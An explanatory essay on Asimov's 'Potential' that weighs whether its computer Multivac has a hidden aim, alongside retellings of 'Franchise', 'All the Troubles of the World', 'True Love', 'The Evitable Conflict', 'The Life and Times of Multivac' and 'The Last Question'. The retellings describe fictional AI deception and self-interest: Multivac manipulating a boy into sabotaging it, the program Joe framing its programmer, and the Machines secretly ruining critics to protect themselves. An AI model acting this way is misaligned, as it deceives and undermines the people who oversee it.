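# Isaac Asimov's short story "Potential" and the aims of its computer, Multivac

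## "Potential" (1983): its publication, its plot and what Multivac does in it

"Potential" is a 1983 short story by Isaac Asimov in which a giant computer, Multivac, identifies a boy whose genes could make him telepathic. Scientists examine the boy and find no sign of telepathy, but he has a different, more dangerous talent that he keeps secret.

In one description, the story is about a computer with a hidden agenda. For that to be right, Multivac would have to pursue a goal that the people it serves did not give it, and conceal that goal from them. The published summaries point instead to a secret of the boy's.

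### Asimov and Multivac

Asimov (1920–1992) taught biochemistry at Boston University and wrote a great deal of fiction and popular science. His Foundation and robot stories made him well known, though TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, suggests that he is perhaps most famous for two single stories, "Nightfall" and "The Last Question". The Foundation stories follow the fall of a galactic empire and a plan to shorten the dark age after it. The robot stories are based on the Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that require a robot not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

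Multivac, the giant and usually government-run computer in a loose series of stories that began in 1955, belongs to neither cycle. Asimov based its name on a misreading of UNIVAC, an early American mainframe whose name was short for Universal Automatic Computer. He recalled in his autobiography, *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), that he had taken it to mean "uni-vac", a machine with one vacuum tube (a glass valve used for switching in early computers). His fictional computer was much bigger, so he called it Multivac. In "The Last Question" (1956), a character half remembers that the "ac" stands for "analog computer", which matches neither the real acronym nor Asimov's misreading.

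The usual list of Multivac stories has fifteen titles. Seven date from the 1950s: "Question", which Asimov later withdrew, "Franchise", "Someday", "The Last Question", "Jokester", "All the Troubles of the World" and "Anniversary". Three are from the 1960s: "The Machine That Won the War", "My Son, the Physicist" and "Key Item". Four are from the 1970s: "The Life and Times of Multivac", "Point of View", "True Love" and "It Is Coming". "Potential" comes last, four years after "It Is Coming", and is the only one from the 1980s.

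The fifteen Multivac stories do not describe one consistent machine. Multivac is half a mile long and three storeys high in "Franchise", at least as far as the public knows, and fills the whole of Washington, D.C., in "All the Troubles of the World". A few experts operate it from complicated consoles in the early stories, but anybody can use a terminal in later ones. TV Tropes treats "The Last Question" as a stand-alone story. Multivac's motives in one story are therefore weak evidence of its motives in another.

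Multivac's job changes less from story to story than its hardware does. It answers people's questions, though in some stories it also directs the economy or human development. In *Spoiler Alert*, the critic Aaron Jaffe uses terms from AI control to describe it as both an "oracle" and a "nanny". An oracle in this sense only answers questions, while a nanny watches over people and steers them away from harm. The difference matters for "Potential" because a nanny needs some standing goal of its own to act on, and an oracle can do without one.

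### Publication

*Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* published the story in its February 1983 issue (volume 7, number 2), edited by Shawna McCarthy. Neil Holford's *Potential*, an entry in his online bibliography, places it on pages 32 to 41, with an illustration by Broeck Steadman across the first two. FantLab's *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine, February 1983* also lists Asimov's article "More Asimov?" at the front of the issue and Greg Bear's novella "Hardfought" towards the back.

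Donald A. Wollheim then picked the story for *The 1984 Annual World's Best SF*, a paperback anthology from DAW Books. According to FantLab's page numbers for the anthology, it takes up eight pages, directly after Greg Bear's "Blood Music".

"Potential" appears in only one collection of Asimov's own work, *Science Fiction by Asimov*, a small book of stories and one poem that Davis Publications, the magazine's publisher, gave away to subscribers in 1986. *The Complete Robot* came out in 1982, too early to include the story, and *The Winds of Change* (1983) does not have it either.

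Holford lists the Wollheim anthology and the giveaway book as the only reprints, but there was a third. Open Library's contents list for *Tales from Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine: Short Stories for Young Adults* includes "Potential" among seventeen stories. Sheila Williams and Cynthia Manson edited the anthology, and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich published it in October 1986.

### The plot

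This account relies on three summaries of the story, each one or two sentences long. They agree where they overlap, and each includes something the others lack.

According to the reviewer austinbeeman, scientists in "Potential" investigate a young man because Multivac, the giant computer, has told them that he has the DNA for telepathy. Gene patterns had appeared in the series before. In "The Life and Times of Multivac", which Creative Computing (1976) reprinted, a man works on mathematical problems based on them, and the woman he is talking to dismisses the work as a game.

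Read Me a Story, Ink's *Potential*, an entry in a database of children's stories, describes the characters. A boy named Roland gardens, and his parents, his employer and two scientists all wrongly conclude that gardening is the only thing he is good for.

They have some excuse, since the investigation finds no telepathy, according to a third summary, by a reviewer of Asimov's fiction. None of the three summaries describes how the scientists tested Roland. Their failure doesn't necessarily mean that Multivac misread the genes, since a person can carry the genes for a trait and never develop it. According to the summaries, Multivac's finding was about what Roland might be able to do, which is his potential, the word used in the title.

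The third summary also includes a plot twist that the other two omit or only hint at. Roland does have a talent, one more dangerous than telepathy, and he hides it. The reviewer does not say what the talent is or whether Roland ever uses it.

### Does Multivac have a hidden aim?

The summaries don't make clear whether the scientists asked Multivac to search for telepaths or whether it identified the boy, Roland, unprompted. "Scientists investigate a young man on the computer's word" fits both readings. The first seems likelier, because Multivac mostly answers questions across the series, but it makes plans of its own in "All the Troubles of the World", so that pattern doesn't settle the question. Even an unprompted report would fall well short of showing a hidden aim, because Multivac tells the scientists what it has found and they go and check.

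The summaries contain only one case of concealment, by Roland. A defender of the "hidden agenda" reading could still point to his second, dangerous talent. Multivac evidently had data on the boy's genes, yet the scientists heard only about telepathy. If the second talent was in those genes too, perhaps Multivac knew and kept quiet for reasons of its own.

This is possible, but it assumes without evidence that the second talent is genetic, that Multivac could recognise it, and that Multivac chose to leave it out. A more mundane explanation is that Multivac reported only the genes for telepathy because those were the genes it was looking for.

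The rest of the plot could also happen the same way if Multivac had no purpose beyond answering people's questions. Multivac names a boy, Roland, and the scientists examine him for that reason. They find nothing, and Roland, who has good reason to avoid scientists' interest, doesn't correct them.

None of the summaries mentions a scheme by Multivac. The two shortest are weak evidence that there isn't one, since each is a single sentence and leaves out nearly everything. The third is better evidence. Its writer gives away the boy's secret, which looks like the story's main surprise, so he or she would probably have mentioned a scheming Multivac if the story had one.

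So the description is unsupported and probably wrong. The summaries are too short to rule it out, because a single late paragraph in the story could show that Multivac wanted Roland found for a purpose it kept from the scientists. Someone may have attributed the boy's secret to Multivac, or confused the story with "All the Troubles of the World", which is about a secret plan by Multivac.

### Reception

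The award list in Author Wars' *Potential* lists the story as a nominee in the short story category of the 1984 *Locus* poll. Readers of *Locus*, the American science fiction trade magazine, vote each year on the best work of the previous year.

Wollheim's choice of the story was also a compliment. He took other Asimov stories for his annual, and sfadb's *Donald A. Wollheim : Annual World's Best SF* lists "Potential" alongside "Stranger in Paradise" and "The Bicentennial Man". "The Bicentennial Man" is among Asimov's most admired works, but "Potential" has never had that standing. When austinbeeman graded the ten stories in the 1984 volume, he rated seven good or great and "Potential" one of two that were "average". Read Me a Story, Ink lists the story as reading for fifth-graders as well as adults.

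The reviewer who mentions Roland's hidden talent is much harsher. He ranks "Potential" among the weakest Multivac stories and finds no real substance in it. He had forgotten it existed until he reread *Science Fiction by Asimov*.

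## Three stories in which a computer singles out one person: "Franchise", "All the Troubles of the World" and "True Love"

Before "Potential", Asimov had written at least three stories in which a computer picks one person out of a whole population. In all three, the reader learns who wanted the person picked and why. Multivac has no visible aim of its own in "Franchise". In "All the Troubles of the World", Multivac hides an aim of its own, and so does Joe, the computer program that narrates "True Love".

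### "Franchise" (1955)

In 1952 a UNIVAC computer correctly predicted the result of the American presidential election. "Franchise", which the magazine *If* published in August 1955 and Asimov reprinted in *Robot Dreams* (1986), takes that idea to its extreme. An old man, Matthew, tells his granddaughter that people got tired of waiting up all night for the count, so they invented machines that compared the first few votes with earlier results from the same places. The machines grew and needed fewer and fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one voter.

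In 2008 that voter is Norman Muller, Matthew's son-in-law, who works as a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana. Only men between twenty and sixty are eligible, and Norman's wife puts the odds against any one of them being chosen at about fifty million to one.

The government orders the selection, as it does at every election. A secret service agent named Handley comes to the house, informs Norman on the President's behalf, and explains why Multivac chose him. It has billions of facts about the country, but it can't work out from them how people's minds will react to events. Since Americans all influence one another, it can survey one mind and estimate the rest from that. Norman isn't the cleverest or the luckiest man available, just the most representative one that year. (Physicists later named a statistical shortcut after the story: an "Asimov data set" is a single representative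 data set that stands in for a large batch of simulated ones.)

Handley's men keep newspapers out of the house and disconnect the television, so that nothing sways Norman before the day. They then drive him to a hospital with a link to Multivac, which is underground somewhere else. Technicians read him its questions and record his answers along with his blood pressure, heartbeat, skin conductivity and brain waves. The readings are meant to show how strongly he feels about each subject, which his words alone might not, and aren't used to check for lies. The session lasts nearly three hours, and the one question he can remember afterwards is about the price of eggs. Multivac needs another hour to combine his answers with the rest of its data, and then he can go home. When he asks who won, the senior technician, Paulson, won't tell him.

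People, not Multivac, impose the secrecy in "Franchise". Norman has to sign a promise never to reveal the questions or his answers. Paulson explains that the less outsiders know about Multivac, the less they can pressure the men who service it. Multivac's only words in the story are its questions, which arrive as holes punched in slips of metal foil, and none of the questions Asimov reports suggests that it prefers one candidate to another.

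If Multivac did have a preference, it could fix the election without being caught, but Asimov leaves no clue to a motive. Nobody else votes, so there is no count to compare with its result. Paulson admits that the questions may make no sense even to the technicians. Handley concedes that Multivac makes mistakes (in 1993 its chosen voter died of a stroke two hours before anyone was due to notify him), but he still treats its decisions as beyond question. The story never names the winner, which it would surely have to do if the point were that Multivac had fixed the election.

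In "Franchise", Asimov makes fun of the people. Norman is terrified at first because voters still blame a farmer, MacComber, for the bad administration that followed his turn in 1988. By the end Norman is very proud of having exercised the franchise for the whole country, although nobody asked him which candidate he wanted.

As in "Potential", Multivac names one man and officials examine him on that basis, but here the reader knows who asked for the name and why.

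### "All the Troubles of the World" (1958)

Multivac has a far bigger job in "All the Troubles of the World", which first appeared in *Super-Science Fiction* in April 1958. It runs the economy and holds a file on each of the four billion people on Earth. Every day it uses those files to predict what people are likely to do the next day, and it sends the authorities a list of probable crimes. They step in before the crimes happen. The system has nearly wiped out murder, and the politician in charge of it, Bernard Gulliman, hopes to be the first chairman to get through his one-year term without a murder.

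Adults have to report their most private thoughts and deeds to Multivac. In return, anyone can walk into a local station, type in a personal problem and get an answer within minutes.

One morning Multivac reports a 12.3 percent probability of a crime that has never come up before. It names Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore, and lists no accomplices. Gulliman's coordinator, Ali Othman, and his assistant, Rafe Leemy, leave the crime off the list they give their boss because they expect him to panic and get in the way. Asimov doesn't tell the reader what the crime is either, apart from a remark that it is much worse than murder.

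Othman has Manners watched, then puts him under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 percent. Leemy wonders whether accomplices are hurrying to act before the police find them, but Othman thinks accomplices would scatter. He has Manners arrested, and the probability reaches 22.4 percent. A "psychic probe" of the prisoner finds no sign of a crime, and Othman begins to ask whether Multivac has gone crazy.

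The plan depends on the arrest. Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, listens behind a door as an officer drags his father away. Earlier that day, at the ceremony where his older brother became a legal adult, Ben heard an official tell the crowd that Multivac would help anybody with a personal problem, so he goes to ask it for help. The guard at the back door lets him out because the orders cover only his father.

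At the Baltimore station Ben types that his father is under arrest for planning some crime, and asks whether there is any way to help him. Multivac prints a long list of directions. Ben is to take the expressway to Washington, get off at the Connecticut Avenue stop, tell the guard at a special exit that he is a courier for a Dr. Trumbull, and go into the machine's interior. There he must find a small lever and push it down when a certain light turns red. Ben can't see what any of this has to do with his father, but he trusts Multivac and runs for the expressway.

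Othman works out his mistake when an officer phones to say that the younger son is missing. Multivac keeps a child's information in the father's file until the child turns eighteen, so a warning about "Joseph Manners" could mean Ben. Othman orders every available man to look for the boy, and within minutes the probability falls for the first time, to 19.6 percent. The officers trace Ben to the station, find a record of his question and the answer, and send it to headquarters. Othman reads it and faints. He then has to tell Gulliman that the crime is the assassination of Multivac. By then the probability is under 4 percent, and two men catch Ben inside the machine as he follows the last of his directions.

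Pushing the lever would have burned out enough circuits to require a month of repairs. Gulliman says that even a short breakdown would have brought down the government and the economy.

Othman then explains that Multivac chose the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages, so the guards would let him through, and that it deliberately failed to distinguish the father from the son. Its warning got the father arrested, although nobody in the family intended any harm. The arrest led Ben to ask Multivac for help, and its answer sent him to the lever.

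The officials' response was therefore part of the mechanism, which also explains the figures that baffled Othman. Each measure against Joseph Manners brought his arrest closer or carried it out, which made Ben more likely to go to the station. The figure dropped once Othman started looking for the right person.

Multivac's choice of Ben to attend the ceremony may also have been part of the plan, though Othman doesn't mention it. Ben and his parents had all applied for tickets, and Multivac picked Ben, who then heard the speech that gave him the idea of asking for help. This fits the plan, but Asimov never says that Multivac did it on purpose, and it may just be a convenient way to get Ben into the stadium.

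Multivac never seems to lie outright about the crime. Its warning is accurate under its own filing rules but omits the fact that would have made it useful. Even its advice to Ben works in a way, since his father goes free. Othman attributes this to inexperience as much as to honesty. Multivac could not override its instructions to report the rising danger to itself, or avoid keeping a record of what it told the boy. He warns Gulliman, "With further practice, it will probably learn deceit," and he expects it to succeed eventually.

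He judges the plan a little too harshly. The first warning can't have been a blunder, because without it nobody would have arrested Ben's father and Ben would have had nothing to ask. The stream of updates that followed and the stored copy of its directions gave Multivac away.

Othman also thinks he knows the motive, which is that Multivac is tired. For fifty years people have loaded their secrets, fears and crimes onto it, and it has become so complex that it reacts like a living thing. Gulliman had asked it whether it could predict disease as well as crime, but nobody had asked whether it wanted to. It reported that it could, and he was about to add this work to its load.

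Gulliman calls the theory madness, so Othman tests it by typing a question on the terminal in Gulliman's office: "Multivac, what do you yourself want more than anything else?" After a long pause, a card comes out with the answer, "I want to die."

Asimov said he took this punch line from an old tale about a sibyl, or prophetess. He probably meant the tale in Petronius's Roman novel *Satyricon*, in which the Sibyl of Cumae hangs in a jar and gives the same reply to boys who ask what she wants.

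That card makes this the clearest example of a hidden aim in the Multivac stories. Without it, the reader would have only the word of an exhausted official who had misread the case all day. Nobody gave Multivac the goal of dying, and it steered the police and a frightened boy towards that goal without telling them. Yet it answers plainly when someone first asks what it wants. It shows no wish to rule anybody, although its death would cause terrible suffering among the people who depend on it.

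In both "All the Troubles of the World" and "Potential", Multivac brings a boy to the authorities' attention. In the first story, Multivac has a secret and uses the boy, Ben, who is innocent. In the known plot of "Potential", the boy is the one with the secret.

### "True Love" (1977)

The magazine *American Way* asked Asimov for a Valentine's Day story for its February 1977 issue. He wrote "True Love", about a computer program that finds a woman for its programmer and then keeps her for itself.

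The narrator of "True Love" is a computer program named Joe. Its programmer, Milton Davidson, is nearly forty and has never found the right woman. He is tired of improving Joe to solve the world's problems and wants help with his own. The search is for Milton himself, and he knows he has to hide it from his employers. Joe can reach the records of every person in the world, and Milton tells it to eliminate people by groups until one perfect woman remains.

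Joe begins by dropping 3,784,982,874 men, which leaves 3,786,112,090 women. Milton then sets limits on age, IQ and height, and rules out women with living children, certain genetic characteristics or red hair. After two weeks, 235 women are left. Milton brings in pictures of three beauty contest winners, and Joe finds eight women on the list who resemble them.

Joe then arranges for the eight women to get jobs at Milton's workplace, one at a time. A program isn't supposed to move people for personal reasons, but Milton has altered Joe so that it can. Milton meets all eight and likes none of them enough. Joe asks him, "Do you please them?" Milton realises that he has been looking for a woman who suits him without considering whether he would suit her.

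Milton decides to match personalities. Joe arranges psychiatric examinations for the other 227 women, again contrary to its original instructions, while Milton spends weeks telling it about his childhood, his family and the women he has admired from a distance. He also keeps adjusting Joe to think more like him, because he thinks a program that understood him well enough would recognise the right woman.

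That is how the assigned search turns into an aim of Joe's own. At the start, Joe compares records against a list of requirements that mean nothing to it. By the end, Milton has made Joe nearly a copy of himself and is using Joe's reaction as the test, so any woman who passes will appeal to Joe as much as to Milton. The search finds Charity Jones, who works at a library in Wichita. But Joe is now a rival suitor with the same taste as Milton, and Joe alone controls the records.

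Milton has also given Joe everything it needs to get rid of him. He taught it to move people between jobs without anyone noticing, and he told it to keep the additions to his file secret. He also told it so much about his past that it knows about an offence he committed in office ten years earlier. Joe arranges for the authorities to learn of the offence, and they arrest Milton. He can't expose Joe, because what they did with the women's records would make his own case much worse.

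Asimov reveals the change gradually, through Joe's language. The early sentences are short and flat. Then Joe remarks that its speech is coming to resemble Milton's, and soon it talks about "the woman we choose" and how well Charity's data fit "ours". When it finds her, it says, "It fit me." An even earlier hint is easy to miss on a first reading. Joe advises Milton that looks are secondary, and that they should find somebody who won't care how he looks "or how anyone would look". This is decent advice for a lonely man, but it also helps Joe as a suitor, because Joe has no body.

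Joe never says when it decided to take Milton's place, so the advice may have been sincere at the time. The reader learns of the betrayal only after the arrest, the day before Charity is due to arrive. Joe plans to teach her how to operate it and to tell her, "I am Joe, and you are my true love." Nothing suggests that she knows about this plan.

Joe calls itself both Milton's private program and part of the "Multivac-complex", with connections to other parts all over the world. Only this one altered program wants Charity. The rest of the complex supplies the records and shows no sign of wanting anything, so "True Love" is poor evidence for a hidden aim in Multivac as a whole.

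Joe is also classified as a robot. Asimov (1982) put the story under the heading "Some Immobile Robots" in *The Complete Robot*, and the Asimov Fandom wiki's *True Love* page lists it in both the Multivac and the Robot series. The heading makes sense given Asimov's early robot stories. In his introduction to *Robot Dreams*, he recalled that they included machines too huge to move, which could only think and report their thoughts. He called them "brains" because it hadn't occurred to him to call them computers.

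If Joe is a robot, however, it is hard to see how the Three Laws of Robotics apply to it, since having Milton arrested seems clearly to harm a human being. The story doesn't mention the laws. The only restraints on Joe are its original instructions, which Milton has already taught it to ignore.

In "True Love", as in "Potential", genetic records help a computer single out one person. Joe, the computer in "True Love", hides its discovery from the man who ordered the search, while Multivac tells the scientists about Roland and lets them examine him.

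## Three stories in which computers act for humanity as a whole: "The Evitable Conflict", "The Life and Times of Multivac" and "The Last Question"

Multivac wants to die in "All the Troubles of the World", and Joe wants Charity Jones. The computers in "The Evitable Conflict", "The Life and Times of Multivac" and "The Last Question" work for humanity as a whole, which makes a hidden aim harder to spot. A computer that wants only what is good for people can still decide by itself what that is and keep the decision from them, as may be happening in "The Evitable Conflict". In the other two stories, people know what the computer is doing or could find out by asking it.

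### "The Evitable Conflict" (1950)

*Astounding Science Fiction* published "The Evitable Conflict" in June 1950, five years before Multivac first appeared, and Asimov ended *I, Robot* with it later that year. The story's computers, called the Machines, are robots with "positronic" brains, which Asimov invented. They therefore obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which date from his story "Runaround" (1942) and put human safety first, obedience second and self-protection last.

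"The Evitable Conflict" is set in 2052, when the Earth's four Regions have formed a federation with a world government and each Region has its own Machine. The Machines direct the economy so well that unemployment, shortages and war are over. They can't force anyone to follow their directions, but people generally do because the advice is so good. Nobody can check the advice, because even the mathematicians who designed the first positronic brain in the series can't follow the Machines' workings in detail. They used that brain to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process until the tenth step produced the Machines.

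Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, is worried about small mistakes. World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid people off. Byerley admits that none of this matters much in itself. But waste in the Eastern Region has grown about a hundredfold since its Machine's first years, to just under a tenth of one percent of output, and he fears that war will return if the Machines fail.

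Byerley takes the problem to Susan Calvin, who studies the minds of robots for the company U.S. Robots. By then he has ruled out two explanations. The company's research director, Vincent Silver, told him that the Machines correct themselves and can't go wrong. An official in the Northern Region told him that nobody can feed them false data, because they reject any figure that doesn't fit the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. He has also asked a Machine directly. He gave it the original data on steel, its own answer and the surplus that followed, and asked it to account for the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

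Byerley's own theory is that the Society for Humanity is committing sabotage. The Society is a small group of powerful people, mostly Northerners, who resent taking directions from the Machines. Its members include five directors of World Steel; at least one of the men involved in the Almaden mines; Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer whose excavation caved in; and Rama Vrasayana, who lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor. Byerley believes that these people receive correct directions and ignore them, so that the economy falters and the public turns against the Machines. He intends to outlaw the Society and make every applicant for an executive job swear that he doesn't belong to it.

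Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. She says such sabotage can't work because the Machines learn from disobedience. For example, if a manager always makes ten percent more steel than his Machine tells him to, it can lower his target until he makes the right amount. Any surplus that remains is one the Machine has allowed.

Her explanation of why it would do so starts from the First Law. The law protects individual human beings, but the Machines work for all of humanity, so she thinks they follow a broader version, under which "No Machine may harm humanity" or let it come to harm. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause of it is the destruction of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves, although self-preservation ranks last in the Three Laws.

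According to Calvin, the Machines are making mistakes on purpose to push out the people who threaten them. Vrasayana has lost his plant and Villafranca has resigned. The company that ran the Almaden mines is selling them to local Spaniards, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry. The Machines do as little damage as they can. Vrasayana, for example, now works as an engineer in the plant that beat his, with less pay and responsibility.

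She reads the Machine's reply about the steel in the same way. It said only that it would admit no explanation, not that there was none. Learning that the Machines were steering them would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which is a form of harm. The law that makes the Machines act against their opponents therefore also makes them keep quiet about it.

The errors are facts in the story, but Calvin infers the motive. When Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees, calling it "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Two things Byerley heard on a tour of the Regions support her guess. Villafranca insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, and an official in Shanghai was surprised that the Machine hadn't warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. Sabotage by the Society doesn't explain the missing warning, and it explains Villafranca's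 complaint only if he was lying to save his reputation, as the official who told Byerley about it assumed.

The rest of Calvin's case is weaker. Early on she says that her method is almost useless on the Machines because they are too specialised to have personalities, yet she later explains how they reason about human pride. Silver had a simpler explanation for the Machine's reply. He suggested that the First Law might stop it from answering when the data implied that it could harm somebody. She also leaves out the laid-off workers at Tientsin, whom nobody connects with the Society.

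Calvin had the idea of a considerate secret ruler long before this case. In "Evidence", the previous story in the book, she says that a robot would govern better than any human being, but would have to step down after a decent term because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. She came to believe that Byerley, the character in "The Evitable Conflict" who is most upset by the thought of secret robot rule, was such a robot himself. He had his body destroyed when he died, so nobody can prove it.

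Calvin makes one prediction that could test her theory. She says Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he moves against the Society, but the story ends before he tries. Asimov probably still wants readers to believe her, since she has the last word and he offers no other solution to the puzzle.

Everybody knows that the Machines' makers gave them the goal of protecting people, but Calvin thinks the Machines conceal how they pursue it. She thinks they may be ruining their critics and choosing what kind of society people should live in, though nobody told them to do either. If people would be happier as farmers or in a rigid caste system, the Machines would have to lead them there, preferably without telling them. That would be a hidden aim, even though the Machines derived it from an assigned one.

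Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, because humanity never had any say in its future and was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and the fortunes of war. But the climate, unlike the Machines, doesn't plan people's future, and people were free to study it and tell one another what they found. Calvin also doesn't seem to take the need for silence very seriously, since five years later she tells the whole story to a journalist, which by her own argument should hurt his readers.

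Writers on AI safety still use the story. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites the Machines as a fictional case in which computers following a rule against harm calculate that they should quietly limit human interference. Asimov later formalized Calvin's broader First Law as the Zeroth Law (1985), which ranks above the other three. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes all four laws among its standards for judging a language model's answers.

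### "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975)

*The New York Times Magazine* published "The Life and Times of Multivac" on 5 January 1975. It was the first fiction the newspaper had commissioned. The headnote in the *Creative Computing* reprint presents the story as a way to consider "man versus machine" without the distractions of the present day.

Catastrophes have killed most of humanity. Computers saved the survivors, directed the recovery and improved their own designs until they all merged into Multivac. It now looks after five million people, with fifty million robots to do the work. The people live long, comfortable lives, but they need Multivac's permission to have children or take up an occupation. They can say whatever they like about Multivac, which stops or punishes only acts, because talk changes nothing.

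Asimov begins with the trial of Simon Hines, who has attacked one of Multivac's outlets, the terminals through which people speak to it. Multivac is the judge. Ronald Bakst, a designer of mathematical games, gives evidence against him, and Hines loses the right to work for two years. Bakst once belonged to the Congress, a self-appointed group of fourteen people who want to be free of Multivac, and its members now regard him as a traitor.

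His partner, Noreen, comes to tell him so. He reminds her that people live long, secure and happy lives. "We live worthlessly now," she answers. She thinks more help from Multivac will soften people until they die out. In her view, people could run the robots, farms and mines well enough themselves. But when he asks whether she wants the old world back, she shakes her head violently.

Bakst then asks Multivac for a private interview and brings it a problem about combinations of human genes. Multivac objects that the problem is too big, because a human cell has six billion genes with about fifty known variations of each, which makes fifty to the power of six billion combinations. Even listing them would have barely begun by the end of the universe. (Asimov's gene count is far too high. People have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and six billion is about the number of DNA letter pairs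 in a cell.)

Bakst replies that he doesn't need a full list. Some combinations are more likely than others, and Multivac could greatly reduce the work by building one probability on another. Multivac asks, "How could I justify this to myself?" Bakst suggests that the right combination might produce people who are more content to leave decisions to Multivac. Multivac decides that this would be good and sets to work.

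The trap depends on Multivac's benevolence. By its standards, people would be happiest if they accepted its rule, and it won't let anything stand in the way of human happiness. It therefore puts all its spare capacity into a problem that is too large even for it. Over the next two months, connections occasionally fail and small things go wrong.

Meanwhile the Congress finds out about the project and accuses Bakst of trying to breed a race of willing slaves. He isn't surprised that they know, and points out that they only had to ask Multivac. So Multivac isn't hiding the plan, even though it is a plan to redesign humanity for obedience.

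Bakst now explains why he chose to meet them at Denver. In another of his games he has proved that every network like Multivac, however many backups it has, contains at least one point where all the currents can come together under certain conditions. If somebody breaks the network there, other parts overload and fail, overloading still more parts until the whole network fails. Multivac's weak point is at Denver. It knows this and guards the place, but it is distracted and it trusts Bakst. He walks up to the machinery and pulls a joint apart, and Multivac shuts down for good.

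Here the human, Bakst, hides his aim from the computer. He left the Congress and testified against Hines to win Multivac's goodwill, and he let his friends despise him for it. Most of what he tells Multivac is true. The gene problem is real, and so is the use he suggests for the answer. His main lie is his claim to accept Multivac's decisions as good for humanity.

Multivac was already analysing human genes in "The Life and Times of Multivac", published eight years before "Potential". There it looks for combinations that could produce a new kind of person, whereas in "Potential" it finds one in a living boy. A reader who remembers the earlier story might reasonably distrust the later Multivac, because the first project would have secured Multivac's power. But a man proposed that project, and Multivac did not hide it.

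When Multivac is dead, Bakst tells the fourteen members of the Congress that he has given them their freedom. They stare at him without a word. He says sharply that they have talked of freedom and now they have it. The story ends with him asking, less certainly, "Isn't that what you want?"

They may be in shock, since Asimov describes them as stupefied and only moments have passed. Bakst's uncertainty suggests that they may have enjoyed demanding freedom only as long as they had no chance of getting it, which would be worse. They can't change their minds now, because nobody can rebuild Multivac. The robots in the distance are still working, so the world hasn't collapsed yet, but people will have to learn to run it. Nobody asked the other five million people what they wanted. Bakst decided for them, as Multivac used to, but unlike Multivac he kept his decision secret until he had carried it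 out.

### "The Last Question" (1956)

*Science Fiction Quarterly* published "The Last Question" in November 1956, and it was Asimov's favourite among his own short stories. It follows one question through six computers and ten trillion years.

Two of Multivac's attendants, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, are drinking together on 21 May 2061. A week earlier, thanks to Multivac, the Earth switched from coal and uranium to solar energy. Adell says that people now have all the energy they will ever need. Lupov says that it will last only until the Sun burns out, and that the other stars will go too, because of entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. It tends to rise in a closed system and doesn't fall back, so everything eventually runs down. For a five-dollar bet, Adell asks Multivac how the entropy of the universe could be massively decreased.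 Multivac prints, "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER."

The question next comes up on a spaceship carrying a family to a new planet. The father, Jerrodd, mentions that the stars will run down, and his two small daughters are so upset that he promises to ask Microvac, the ship's computer, how to turn them on again. Microvac prints the same five words that Multivac did, but Jerrodd tells the girls that it will take care of everything when the time comes, and he destroys the strip. This is the only deception in the story, and a human commits it. What he tells the girls turns out to be more or less true.

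By the time of the Galactic AC, some twenty thousand years after Adell's bet, people are immortal and have almost filled the galaxy. Their numbers double every ten years. At that rate they would fill a thousand galaxies within a century and a million within two centuries. (One of Asimov's characters says a million would take a thousand years, which is a slip.) They would run out of energy even sooner than space. The Galactic AC doesn't have enough data to answer the question either.

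Much later, human minds wander between galaxies while their bodies stay on the planets. One of them, Zee Prime, learns that humanity's original sun is now a white dwarf, the small, dim remains of a star. He asks the Universal AC how to keep stars from dying, gets the usual reply, and unhappily starts collecting hydrogen to make a small star of his own.

When all human minds have become one, they put the question to the Cosmic AC, which answers in more detail that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years and still doesn't have enough. It says that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, but it can't tell them when it will solve this one. They ask whether it will keep working on the problem, and it says that it will.

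Finally the stars go out. Human minds merge one by one with the last computer, known only as AC, and the last of them asks the question for the sixth time in the story. AC still can't answer. Then matter, energy, space and time come to an end, and AC continues to exist only because it has one question left to answer. It has no more data to collect, so it works through every possible relationship among the data it has, and learns how to reverse entropy. Nobody is left to hear the answer, so AC decides to demonstrate it. It says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", God's words in Genesis, and there is light.

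AC has no hidden aim. People gave the computers this problem, the combined human mind told the Cosmic AC to gather more data on it, and AC can't rest until it has finished. A reader could still be suspicious, because humanity ends up inside the computer and nobody was in a position to object. Each Universal AC designed its own successor, and people had long since stopped taking part in the work, so they could check it no better than Byerley's mathematicians could check the Machines. But Asimov describes the merging as a gain for the people who merge. The computers also could have invented a comforting answer, as Jerrodd did, but each time they admitted that they didn't know.

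Nobody told AC to make a new universe, so that last step is its own decision. It is a natural one, though, because Adell first asked whether people could bring the Sun back after it died, and because AC had nobody left to consult or deceive when it acted.
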